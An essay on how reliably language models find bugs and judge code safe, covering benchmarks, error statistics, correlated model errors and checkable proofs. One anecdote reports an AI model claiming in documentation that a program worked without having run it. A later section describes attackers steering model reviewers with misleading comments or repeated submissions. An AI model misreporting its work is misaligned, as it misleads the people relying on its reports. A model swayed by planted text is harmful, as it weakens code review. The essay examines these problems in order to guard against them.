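Language models have quickly become better at finding bugs. Their scores on CyberGym, an academic benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

A model can read code, infer what it is meant to do, and look for inputs that defeat that purpose. This makes models useful for *logic bugs*, in which a program breaks one of its own rules, often without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using a model to find them:

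- *Agentic code review*: the model explores the code and tests its suspicions.
- *Informal correctness proofs*: the model tries to argue in ordinary language that the code obeys its rules, and a gap in the argument may point to a bug.
- *Fuzzing*, with help from the model.
- *Symbolic execution*: an engine treats the inputs as unknowns and works out which values would take the program down a given path.

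*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the test. The researchers took 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026 in the database SQLite, the compression programs zstd and Brotli, and the image library image-png. They gave the model the faulty source code without the fix. A bug counted as found only if the model submitted an input on which the faulty and fixed versions behaved differently. The model had three runs per bug, with up to 1,000 inputs per run, and needed to succeed in only one. In half of the trials, the researchers also told the model which rule the bug broke.

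| Method, with Claude Mythos 5 | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

The figure of 13 overstates how well symbolic execution did, because the model found those bugs while reading the code and the engine confirmed only two of them. Fuzzing did badly because these bugs rarely cause a failure that a fuzzer can detect.

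Telling the model the rule raised the number of bugs it found with informal proofs from 8 to all 21, so the model could find every one of these bugs once it had a specification to check. Without the rule, even the best method missed 10 of the 21 in three attempts.

Newer models miss fewer bugs. In code review without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Antipov (2026) notes in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that the newer models have memorized some of the old bugs, which may account for part of this gain.

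Memory can't explain the new discoveries. In old versions of the same projects, the models found 316 bugs beyond the original 21. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of these, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127.

The informal proofs also found more than a hundred faults in Linux's eBPF verifier, the part of the kernel that checks small programs before letting them run inside it. This verifier is supposed to be sound, and it tracks ranges of values much as the interval analysis of the table program did. In one case, it wrongly applied a rule that a certain pointer can never be null to comparisons of only 32 bits, and so accepted programs that could read memory they shouldn't. A local user could exploit this fault, which had been there since 2020, to gain higher privileges. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports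 that attempts at formal proof also turned up old bugs in open-source libraries.

A better search can find many more bugs in code that experts have tested for years, as Mozilla's experience with Firefox shows. The Decoder reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla rated 180 of them high-severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, according to a summary on daily.dev. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its April 2026 releases.

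### When a model's report becomes strong evidence

A few months before this work, open-source projects mostly considered AI bug reports a nuisance. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* points out that prompting a model to find a "problem" in code takes almost no effort, while responding to a plausible but wrong report takes a maintainer a long time.

In *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, Liu, Li and colleagues examine one such report, about the download tool cURL. The report claimed that cURL could copy text into a 40-byte buffer too small to hold it. But the code checks the text's reported length just before copying, and stops if the text won't fit. A developer asked why this check was not enough and how the text could end up longer than the buffer.

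The reported cURL bug could happen only if the function that produces the text gave a false length. That function was not in the fragment under discussion, and the real one gives the right length. Liu and colleagues argue that many model reports are like this. The model usually works from part of a program, so its conclusion depends on assumptions about the rest. They call each way of filling in the missing code a *completion*. The cURL report is correct under a completion where the text function gives a false length, but wrong under any reasonable completion.

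Their remedy is to make the model build a *witness*, a complete program that contains the original fragment and shows the error. If the witness needs a text function that returns wrong lengths, a developer can see this strange assumption and reject the report.

A failing run proves an error only in the program that ran. A crash in an isolated function shows that the function fails on some argument, but real callers may never pass that argument. A crash in the finished program, from an input that a user can supply, shows that the error can happen in practice. A proof in incorrectness logic has the same limit as a crash in an isolated function, because the error never happens in practice if no caller can bring about the starting condition P.

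Mozilla's results improved when it put its models inside a harness, a program that gives the model tools and lets it write and run tests that others can reproduce. The harness discards suspected bugs that a test doesn't confirm, so the model can be a useful source of ideas even though its judgment is unreliable. The test needs a good oracle, which is a way to tell whether the software behaved correctly. In the logic-bug study, the researchers could compare the faulty version with a fixed one, but an unknown bug has no fixed version yet.

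Other figures suggest that strong models now raise fairly few false alarms. CyberScoop reports that Mythos flagged 23,019 potential vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic and six outside security firms reviewed 1,752 that the model had rated high or critical, and confirmed over 90% as valid. By October 2026 the total had passed 29,000 candidates, and Anthropic acknowledged that people had managed to review about 6,000. The 90% figure does not measure the share of errors that the model missed, which is what matters when it reports none.

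### How much to conclude from silence

Suppose that 30% of the programs a team writes contain a certain kind of error. The team's tool flags 90% of the faulty programs and, by mistake, 10% of the clean ones. For 1,000 programs, the results would be:

| | Faulty programs | Clean programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool reports an error | 270 | 70 |
| Tool reports nothing | 30 | 630 |

The tool reports nothing for 660 programs, and 30 of these are faulty. By Bayes's theorem, if the tool finds nothing in a program, the chance that the program is faulty falls from 30% to 30/660, or about 4.5%. So when a decent tool finds nothing, that is evidence that the program has no errors.

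The result depends heavily on the share of programs assumed to be faulty at the start, and large programs nearly always contain some errors. If 90% of the programs are faulty, the same tool reports nothing on 90 faulty programs and 90 clean ones, so a program with no reported errors still has a 50% chance of containing one. The 90% detection rate also has to apply to the kind of error in question. If the tool never detects that kind, finding nothing doesn't change the chance that the program contains it.

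For a large program, the number of remaining bugs is often more useful to know than the chance that any remain. If a program has 100 bugs and a search has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the search will leave about 10. The chance that it finds all 100 is 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 38,000. Even with a 99% chance of finding each bug, the chance of finding them all is only about 37%. Running the same search again may not help much, because the bugs it missed the first time are the ones it is bad at finding.

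A different approach is to estimate how often a program fails in use. Suppose each trial fails with probability p. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After a million random tests without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 random inputs in a million cause one. This bound is correct for the rare-error variant, even though the program is faulty, because only one input in 4.3 billion causes a failure.

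Such bounds are useful for modest targets but not for extreme ones. For the most critical functions of an airliner, engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To show this by testing alone, they would need about 3 billion hours (roughly 340,000 years) without a failure. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would still take about 34 years, and they would have to start again after any change to the program.

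In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded that no statistical method avoids this problem. One proposal was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the versions fail independently, two will rarely fail together. But teams can make the same mistakes, and Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could show that the versions are independent enough.

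Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion through Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If somebody starts with no particular opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for t hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is about t/(t + s). A program that has run for a thousand hours without failing therefore has only about an even chance of running for another thousand. Being confident about a much longer period requires other grounds for trusting the program, such as knowledge of how it works.

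### When an attacker chooses the input

All of these failure rates hold only if future inputs resemble the test inputs, and an attacker deliberately chooses inputs that don't. Random inputs almost never trigger the error in the rare-error variant, but someone who has read the source code can enter 1,000,003 and trigger it every time. For security, the important questions are whether a bad input exists and how hard it is to find.

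Inputs can also change without an attacker. If the number in the table program were a customer number, a growing company would one day reach customer 1,000,003.

*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) criticises checking AI-written code with AI bug finders, because these tools often miss bugs simply because the search didn't reach them. The defender has a limited budget, has to cover the whole program, and can't run tests that would damage a working system. The attacker can concentrate on one target for as long as it takes, and may have a stronger model, better hardware or a useful insight. Next year's models may also find bugs that today's miss.

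Firefox gives some support for this. In November 2026, months after Mozilla had fixed the bugs that Mythos found, OpenAI said that its model GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). Some of these may be in code that Mozilla wrote after the earlier search. Even so, anyone who had assumed that few bugs remained beyond those Mythos found would probably have been wrong.

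An attacker needs only one bug, so a search much weaker than the defender's can still be more likely than not to succeed. Take the program with 100 bugs, of which the defender has found and fixed 90. Suppose an attacker's search has a 10% chance of finding each of the remaining 10, independently of the others. The chance that it finds at least one is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%.

The estimate depends heavily on the independence assumption. If attackers use much the same tools as the defender, they will tend to find bugs the defender has already fixed, and the true chance will be lower than estimated. If their tools find different bugs, the defender's work gives less protection.

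### What a search has to measure

The natural reply to Livshits is that defenders can also run different kinds of search, and that attackers can't use the bugs defenders fix. I find this partly persuasive, and there is good evidence that different searches find different bugs.

<br>

*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google runs on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines, and BigSleep uses a language model to review new code and write test cases. From April to September 2026, BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25%. This way of counting tends to underestimate the overlap, and separate experiments suggest it is roughly 60%. Either way, each tool found many vulnerabilities that the other missed.

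Different language models can also report different flaws in the same code. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test in which the security vendor Echo ran three models on the same code, and 121 potential issues remained after validation. Only one of these appeared in all three models' results, 20 appeared in two, and 100 appeared in just one. A model's findings may vary from run to run, so one would also have to run the same model several times to know whether the models have different strengths.

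The overlap between two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many bugs remain, by the method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose each search finds 40 bugs, with 10 in common. The second search found a quarter of the first one's bugs, so its 40 are probably about a quarter of the total, which would be 160. Together the searches found 70, leaving about 90. With 24 bugs in common, the estimated total would be 67, leaving only 11. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to find the same easy bugs, and it doesn't cover bugs that neither search can find.

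Testers have to measure the detection rate directly, using errors they already know about. Regehr and Livinskii, in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, did this for Alive2, which checks whether a compiler has preserved the meaning of a piece of code. They generated random functions, changed each one slightly, and ran both versions. They kept only the pairs that gave different results, so whenever Alive2 accepted a pair as equivalent, it had missed an error.

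The test errors should resemble the ones that matter, and if a language model is being tested, they must not have been in its training data. There must also be enough of them. In the logic-bug study, informal proofs found all 21 bugs when the model had the rules, but a method that misses 13% of such bugs would still have about a 5% chance of finding all 21.

Bug counts also depend on what is counted. In Google's bug tracker, Groß first found 441 reports from BigSleep and 316 from Fuzzilli. Counting only vulnerabilities reversed the order, to 95 and 178. Removing duplicates and reports that led to no fix reversed it again, to 45 and 37. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that the number of CVEs, the standard public identifiers for vulnerabilities, is not a reliable measure of security on its own, because companies don't have to assign them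 to bugs they find themselves. Mozilla has also stopped grouping such bugs under one identifier, so its CVE count can rise even if the number of bugs doesn't.

Bugs that turn up later are another way to check the detection rate. When a fuzzer misses a bug, matklad recommends improving the fuzzer until it can find that bug and related ones, and only then fixing the program.

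## What a language model's verdict of "safe" is worth

A developer can check a language model's bug report by running the program, but no single run can confirm the model's verdict of "safe". A sound verifier reaches that verdict using a procedure that covers every possible run, while a language model gives at most an explanation in ordinary language.

*From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (Vojdani, 2026) compares the evidence that different techniques produce. For language models, it lists the evidence as "counterexamples & explanations" and the weakness as "makes stuff up". In one of Vojdani's projects, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in the documentation that a program worked. When Vojdani pointed out wrong results, the model replied that it had never run the demonstration.

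*A dual perspective review on large language models and code verification* (2025) covers 50 papers, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and lists false alarms first among the models' weaknesses. Two newer studies show how many errors models miss.

### Verification in plain language

Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, tested how well a model can do the verifier's job by itself. Their system, NLForge, borrows its structure from deductive verification, where each function has a precondition and a postcondition. The difference is that the model writes these contracts itself, largely in plain language, and no prover checks them. NLForge works in three steps:

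1. It extracts the functions from a C or C++ program and works out which ones call which.
2. Starting with functions that call no others, the model summarises what memory each function allocates, releases and initialises, and what its callers must guarantee. One such condition is "p must not have been previously freed".
3. The model checks the body of each function, assuming that the function's own preconditions hold and that the functions it calls behave as summarised. Conditions that the function can't ensure itself become its callers' responsibility.

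This way the model never has to consider a whole program at once, but a mistake in one summary affects every function that relies on it. Suppose the first two lines of the rare-error variant were a separate function, and the model summarised it as "returns a number no larger than 10". The loop would then look safe, and the model's reasoning about it would be correct. But the function returns 1,000,003 for one input, so the summary is wrong, and a prover would have rejected it.

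Li and Song used programs from SV-COMP 2026, an annual competition for verification tools in which the organisers know the right answers. Each task pairs a program with a property, such as having no invalid memory accesses, memory leaks or integer overflows. The results for their three groups of programs add up to 2,786 tasks, of which 1,266 contain an error.

| | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Correct programs passed | "Unknown" |
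| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NLForge with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,262 | 4 | 354 | 1,166 | 0 |
| NLForge with GPT-5.4 | 1,101 | 165 | 230 | 1,290 | 0 |
| NLForge with Qwen3.5-27B | 1,181 | 85 | 330 | 1,190 | 0 |
| NLForge with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1,160 | 106 | 424 | 1,096 | 0 |
| CPAchecker | 1,174 | 0 | 0 | 1,365 | 247 |
| Symbiotic | 1,220 | 2 | 0 | 1,263 | 301 |
| UAutomizer | 620 | 0 | 0 | 1,271 | 895 |

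The last three rows are traditional verifiers. They raised no false alarms, and only Symbiotic missed any errors. But unlike the models, which always gave a verdict, the verifiers answered "unknown" when they couldn't decide.

Sonnet 4.6 was wrong in 4 of its 1,170 "safe" verdicts, or about 1 in 290, and GPT-5.4 was wrong in 165 of 1,455, or about 1 in 9. On these programs, a "safe" verdict from Sonnet was therefore strong evidence, and one from GPT-5.4 was much weaker, even though GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms.

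Sonnet missed few errors partly because it flagged a lot of code. All four errors it missed were in programs that build data structures such as linked lists, and it also raised false alarms on 251 of the 569 correct programs in that group. CPAchecker left 246 tasks in the same group undecided, so the model did worst where a second opinion would have been most useful.

The competition scores "unknown" far above a wrong answer. A tool gets 2 points for passing a correct program, 1 for catching an error and 0 for "unknown", and it loses 16 for a false alarm and 32 for a missed error. On the totals above, CPAchecker would score 3,904, Sonnet −2,198 and GPT-5.4 −5,279. A tool that always answered "unknown" would score 0 and beat all four models. However, Sonnet's negative score comes almost entirely from false alarms, which waste time but don't make its "safe" verdicts less reliable.

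Li and Song also gave three of the models whole programs without summaries, on slightly fewer tasks. The summaries cut Sonnet's missed errors from 18 to 6 and Qwen's from 218 to 97, but they raised Gemini's from 65 to 113. Summaries seem to help only models that can write them reliably. NLForge also skips some calls whose target it can't determine. Li and Song conclude that such tools can support a decision but can't guarantee that a program is correct.

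### How models miss errors

In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) looked at why models miss errors. They asked 14 models for a verdict on each of 500 tasks from SV-COMP 2025. Half the programs had an error, and all were under 400 lines. The models ran without extended reasoning, which may have lowered some scores.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 98.3% of the correct programs and caught 92.0% of the errors. Four models caught fewer than half. The models caught a smaller share of the errors in longer programs. On programs of more than 100 lines, Opus 4.7 caught 82.8%. Mistral Large 3 called most programs of that length safe whether or not they were correct, passing 98.5% of the correct ones and catching only 12.5% of the errors.

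In one run of all 14 models, Bayer and colleagues counted 1,069 missed errors and 148 false alarms. They sorted the missed errors by cause:

| Cause | Missed errors | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model overlooked the case that triggers the error | 474 | 44% |
| The model identified the error but dismissed it | 292 | 27% |
| The model made a mistake in its reasoning | 207 | 19% |
| The model confused "can happen" with "always happens" | 84 | 8% |
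| The analysis was superficial | 12 | 1% |

Claude Opus 4.7 did the sorting, and the researchers reviewed only some of the answers by hand, so the shares are approximate.

The most common cause is to be expected with the rare-error variant, because a model that follows the program only for ordinary values of n will find nothing wrong. The confusion in the fourth row occurred mostly when the question was whether a program always finishes. A model would find that the program can finish and treat that as proof that it always does.

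The dismissed errors are stranger. One program sets a 40-byte record to zero but writes 41 bytes. The model Devstral 2 worked out both sizes correctly, but concluded "This is acceptable" because the extra byte would still be on the stack, the area that holds a function's local variables, and so wouldn't crash the program. Devstral may be right that this program would run without trouble, but the specification forbids any access outside the record, and the prompt didn't ask whether the program would crash.

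Newer models make similar mistakes. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 64 pairs of functions. Each pair had one version with a use-after-free error (the program uses memory it has already released) and one with the error fixed. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each judged 59% of the functions correctly, when guessing would get 50%. The models saw only part of each project, often too little to settle the question, but gave verdicts anyway. Sonnet 5 called one Linux function safe on the grounds that the kernel, by convention, always calls it with a valid argument, which the code it had been shown could not confirm.

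Hu and colleagues had six models record their reasoning in a fixed format so that a program could check it against the code. They found flaws in the reasoning about equally often whether the verdict was right or wrong. For example, 64% of the correct verdicts and 59% of the incorrect ones conflicted with the model's own recorded steps. A plausible explanation is therefore little evidence that a verdict is right unless somebody checks the explanation.

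The studies differ on whether models more often miss errors or raise false alarms. Bayer and colleagues found seven missed errors for every false alarm, but Sonnet 4.6 in NLForge raised nearly 90 false alarms for every error it missed. The models and their instructions both differed, and NLForge instructs the model to look for unmet conditions one function at a time. A missed-error rate therefore describes a model used in a particular way, and changing the prompt may change it.

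### An argument against relying on the verdict alone

These results suggest a general argument:

1. The claim that a program is safe covers every input the program could receive.
2. If a verdict doesn't logically guarantee the claim, it can support the claim only through a known error rate.
3. For new code, and especially for code by a hostile author, the model's error rate is unknown.
4. So the model's verdict alone doesn't justify the claim that the program is safe.

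A fair objection to the opening premise is that people seldom need a guarantee about every input. Someone who writes a script to rename holiday photos wants it to work on those photos. But this objection changes the claim instead of defending the verdict of "safe". "This will probably work today" needs much less evidence than "no input makes this program read outside its table".

The usual objection to requiring a known error rate is that human reviewers also make mistakes, and companies routinely release software on their approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes a bug in an Android driver that both a model-based filter and human reviewers missed. A nearby check made the code look safe, but a negative number from a user could pass the check and cause an overflow.

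I think this objection shows that the argument also applies to people, which seems right. If one person's approval would be enough for a piece of code, so should the approval of a model that misses no more errors than that person on the same kind of code. A model's approval isn't enough for software that needs more than one person's approval, such as flight-control software.

It is harder to say whether models have reached the human error rate. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, a December 2025 essay from the security company Trail of Bits, says they were "not even close", but supports this with an anecdote instead of a measurement. Claude had blamed a crash on a recursive function and rewritten the function, whose author at first found the diagnosis plausible. The crash went away, but the program's output was now empty, and its failing tests exposed the mistake. The real cause was two files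 whose names differed only in capitalisation.

A better objection is that measured reliability can justify belief. People trust medical tests that are sometimes wrong because somebody has measured how often. The argument already allows for this, and it works for some tasks. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) used a model to judge whether submitted attacks exploited a vulnerability, and compared its verdicts with hand-checked labels. The model missed 13 of the 464 successful attacks and wrongly accepted 4 unsuccessful ones, so it is reasonable to use it for this task.

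However, people could check those labels by looking at crashes. To measure how often a model wrongly calls programs safe, researchers need programs whose errors they already know about. A person or a tool has already determined whether those programs have errors, so they may be easier than the programs people would want a model's opinion on. Opus 4.7's detection rate fell on programs of only a few hundred lines, which is a reason not to apply a benchmark figure to a program of a million lines.

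A measured miss rate is almost useless when the program's author is hostile. Sonnet 4.6 missed 4 of 1,266 errors in NLForge, about 0.3%. An attacker with access to the same checker could produce many versions of a program, each with a hidden error, and submit only one that passes. If each version had a 0.3% chance of passing, this would take about 300 tries on average, or about 8 at GPT-5.4's miss rate. The attack fails against a sound verifier unless the attacker finds a false assumption or a fault in the verifier. The same problem could arise without an attacker if a coding model keeps revising its program until a reviewing model approves it.

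An attacker may also be able to influence the verdict without changing what the code does. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises several studies in which verdicts changed in response to comments, descriptions of a change, or notes that an earlier analysis had found the code safe. The findings are mixed, and one study found that misleading comments had no significant effect on the strongest models.

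Models keep improving, and the figures here probably understate what the best current models can do. But even Claude Mythos 5.2 missed some of the bugs in the logic-bug study, and testers have to measure the error rate of each new model. To be 95% confident that a model misses fewer than 1 error in 10,000, they would need to run it on about 30,000 representative faulty programs without a miss. Better models may help more by writing proofs that another program can check, because then nobody needs to know how often the model is wrong.

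The argument shows that a bare verdict of "safe" is not grounds for concluding that a program has no errors. The verdict can still be evidence of safety, because an error is less likely when a tool that usually catches errors reports none.

### When several models agree

Asking more models strengthens the verdict only if they miss different errors. If three models each miss 10% of errors, all three will miss 0.1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they always miss the same errors.

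Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real models fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven model families answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is approximately

n<sub>eff</sub> = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Here φ was 0.391, so nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. By this formula, even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

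When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right 99.99% of the time. The questions were about language, and an answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people, so the exact figures may not carry over to code.

The same pattern appears on questions with more clear-cut answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

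For code, the best evidence comes from Hu and colleagues. All six of their models judged 1,468 functions, and all six missed real vulnerabilities in 37 of them. The functions came in faulty and fixed pairs, so about half were faulty, and the 37 were about 5% of those. If each model had independently missed 40% of the faulty functions, all six would have missed only about 3. All six also wrongly flagged 103 safe functions.

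Choosing better models may not make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between individually accurate models and between models from the same developer.

In the test by the security vendor Echo described in the previous section, three models mostly reported different flaws in the same code. They may still share blind spots, because the test couldn't count flaws that all three missed. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes a similar limit for methods that look for contradictions between models' answers. These methods can't detect a consistent mistake that the models share, because it produces no contradiction.

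Asking one model many times is likely to help even less. In *Beyond QASecClaw*, Al Mamun, Islam and Ameen (2026) gave a small, older model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, eight warnings about null pointers, four of them real, along with evidence from a verifier that included a counterexample for each real error. Over three runs, the model dismissed real errors 11 times out of 12. Splitting the work among five specialist roles gave the same result. With 50 roles, the model used 49 times as much text and still usually dismissed all four errors. The verifier alone classified all eight warnings correctly. A stronger model would probably do better, but the extra roles gave this one no new information.

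Additional models are still useful if the team investigates any objection instead of taking a majority vote. A program then passes only if every model passes it, which can only reduce missed errors but produces more false alarms. A tool that works differently, such as a fuzzer or a sound verifier, is a better addition because it is less likely to make the same mistakes as the models.

### Recording evidence for and against

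Sometimes no sound verifier can settle whether a program is safe, for instance because the program relies on other companies' components whose source code isn't available. For such cases, *Agentic Interpretation* (Mitchell and Wang, 2026) proposes splitting the question into small claims rather than reducing everything to one verdict. A model looks for evidence for and against each claim in the program, its documentation and security advisories, and the system records the strength of the evidence on each side as none, weak or strong.

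Their example is a program that handles payment requests:

```
payload := parseJSON(rawInput)
if verifySignature(payload) then processPayload(payload)
else reject(rawInput)
```

The function `processPayload` reads the amount, recipient and account from the request and submits a transfer. Its source code is available, but the parser and signature checker are third-party components without source. The handler must either reject a request or pass on only fields that are signed, have the right form and belong to the request itself. The last condition matters because a JavaScript object can inherit fields from a shared template. An attacker who can change the template through the parser may be able to add a field that the request doesn't contain.

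In the first round, the model finds general documentation that describes the parser as robust, which is weak support. The documentation for the signature checker is strong evidence that it checks signatures correctly, but it doesn't mention the form of the fields or inherited fields. That omission is only weak evidence that the checker doesn't cover them. The source code of `processPayload` is strong evidence that it does no checks of its own.

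The model then analyzes the components together. Since `processPayload` checks nothing, safety depends on the other two components, so the system has the model examine them again with a narrower question. This time the model searches for attacks on inherited fields and finds a security advisory about that fault in the parser version in use. It also confirms from the documentation that the signature checker doesn't cover such attacks.

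| Claim | Evidence after the first round (for / against) | Evidence at the end (for / against) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The parser is safe | weak / none | weak / strong |
| The signature check is correct | strong / none | strong / none |
| The signature check covers all that the handler needs | none / weak | none / strong |
| `processPayload` checks the fields it uses | none / strong | none / strong |
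| The handler rejects bad signatures | strong / none | strong / none |
| The parts together let only safe fields through | none / weak | none / strong |
| The handler meets its goal | none / weak | none / strong |

If asked a single question about the whole program, the model might have answered "safe" on the grounds that the parser is robust and the signature check is correct. The table shows why both can look good while the handler is unsafe. A reviewer who doubts the result can look up the advisory.

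Mitchell and Wang prove that the procedure always finishes, provided every call to the model finishes. The recorded strength of evidence can only rise. Each of the seven claims has two grades, and each grade can rise at most twice, so there can be at most 28 increases. The system revisits a claim only after a related one has changed, so it eventually has no claims left to revisit. The proof still holds if the model can add new claims, as long as their number is limited.

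The procedure stops when the model's recorded assessments no longer change, but those assessments may all be wrong. Abstract interpretation also repeats its steps until nothing changes, but its final description covers everything the program can do. If the model had never found the advisory, the parser would still have only weak support and nothing against it. The result can also depend on the order in which the model examines the claims. Because grades never fall, the basic procedure can't withdraw strong evidence that turns out to concern a different version of the parser. Mitchell and Wang suggest ways to allow corrections while still guaranteeing that the procedure finishes.

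They also suggest recording how well founded each piece of evidence is. The lowest level is an unsupported claim from the model. The next levels are, in order, a source that someone can look up, a source that applies to the exact version in use, agreement between independent sources, and a check by a tool or a person. The system has to keep these levels separate. If the model gives high confidence that a component is safe, and a tool has confirmed only a small part of that claim, a careless summary might combine the two into "strong evidence, checked by a tool". Because models often share errors, a second model's agreement shouldn't automatically count as an independent source.

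Mitchell and Wang propose a design and leave building and testing a working system to future work. The components and the advisory in their example are invented.

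## Proofs written by a language model and checked by a program

A language model that often misses errors can still write a reliable proof, because another program can check it. A *proof checker* compares each step of a formal proof with the fixed rules of the logic and accepts the proof only if every step follows them. This is easier than finding the proof, and a fairly small program can do it.

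If the checker works correctly, every proof it accepts is valid, whoever wrote it. An accepted proof guarantees the statement it proves, under the stated assumptions, however often its author makes mistakes. A bare verdict of "safe" gives no such guarantee. If a model writes 999 bad proofs and one good one, the bad ones waste some computing time, but the good one is as good as a careful mathematician's. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, writes of language models that it "doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model must try again.

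Repeated attempts are also harmless with a proof checker, because a false statement has no valid proof. The exception is a fault in the checker itself, which a later section discusses. When a model reviews the programs instead, an attacker can resubmit faulty ones until the model approves one.

### Proof-carrying code

The idea is older than language models. George Necula, then at Carnegie Mellon University, developed it in the 1990s and described it in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). Suppose an operating system wants to run a stranger's program inside its kernel, where a bad memory access could crash the whole machine. Necula and Peter Lee used packet filters as a test case, which are small programs that pick out certain network packets. The system could check every memory access while the filter runs, but this would slow the filter down. Necula's alternative has four steps:

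1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, for instance that a filter may read only the packet and write only to its own working memory.
2. The sender supplies the machine code together with its loop invariants and a formal proof that the code obeys the policy.
3. The receiver works out, from the code and the policy, exactly which statement needs a proof.
4. The checker tests whether the proof establishes that statement. If it does, the filter can run without further checks.

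The third step prevents the sender from supplying a valid proof of an easier claim or of a different program. If somebody changes the code in transit, either the proof no longer matches the code and the receiver rejects it, or the proof still matches and the changed code also obeys the policy. The receiver doesn't need to trust the sender's honesty or skill.

Linux's eBPF verifier does a similar job without proofs from the sender. It has to work out why a program is safe, so it is more complicated than a proof checker and has more places where mistakes like the ones Anthropic found can go unnoticed.

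In Necula's time, the proofs came from specially built compilers and theorem provers. A language model can now take the sender's place.

### Two attempts at the table program

To prove that the table program reads only `table[0]` to `table[9]`, a model has to supply a loop invariant. Suppose it first proposes "i lies between 0 and n", which is true whenever n isn't negative. The checker rejects this, and the model then proposes "i is at least 0 and n is at most 10", the invariant from the earlier Hoare-logic proof.

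| Check | First proposal: 0 ≤ i ≤ n | Second proposal: i ≥ 0 and n ≤ 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is true when the loop starts | Fails: if n = −5, then i = 0 is greater than n | Holds: i is 0 and the program has limited n to 10 |
| A pass through the loop keeps it true | Holds: i < n before the pass, so i + 1 ≤ n | Holds: i grows by 1 and n doesn't change |
| Together with i < n, it implies 0 ≤ i ≤ 9 | Fails: it allows i = 20 and n = 50 | Holds: i < n ≤ 10, so i is at most 9 |

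A solver can carry out each check by searching for values that make it fail. The value n = −5 is useful feedback for the model because it shows which case the first proposal doesn't handle. Making an exception for negative n would make the first check pass but not the third, because the first proposal doesn't include the condition that n is at most 10.

The second proposal passes all three checks, which completes the proof. Hu and colleagues found flawed reasoning behind many correct verdicts, but the proof here is valid even if the model reached the correct invariant that way.

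### Using a model to suggest invariants

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quokka*, built a system that works much like this. The model reads a C program and proposes one invariant at the start of a loop. A traditional verifier, UAutomizer, then answers two questions at the same time:

- Is the proposed invariant true on every run?
- Assuming that it is true, does the program meet its specification?

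If the checker proves that the invariant holds on every run, and that the specification holds on every run where the invariant does, then the program meets its specification. Assuming the invariant in the second proof excludes no runs, because the first proof shows that it always holds. If the checker instead finds a violation while assuming the invariant, the specification is false whether or not the invariant is true, because the violating run is a real run of the program. In all other cases the result is "unknown".

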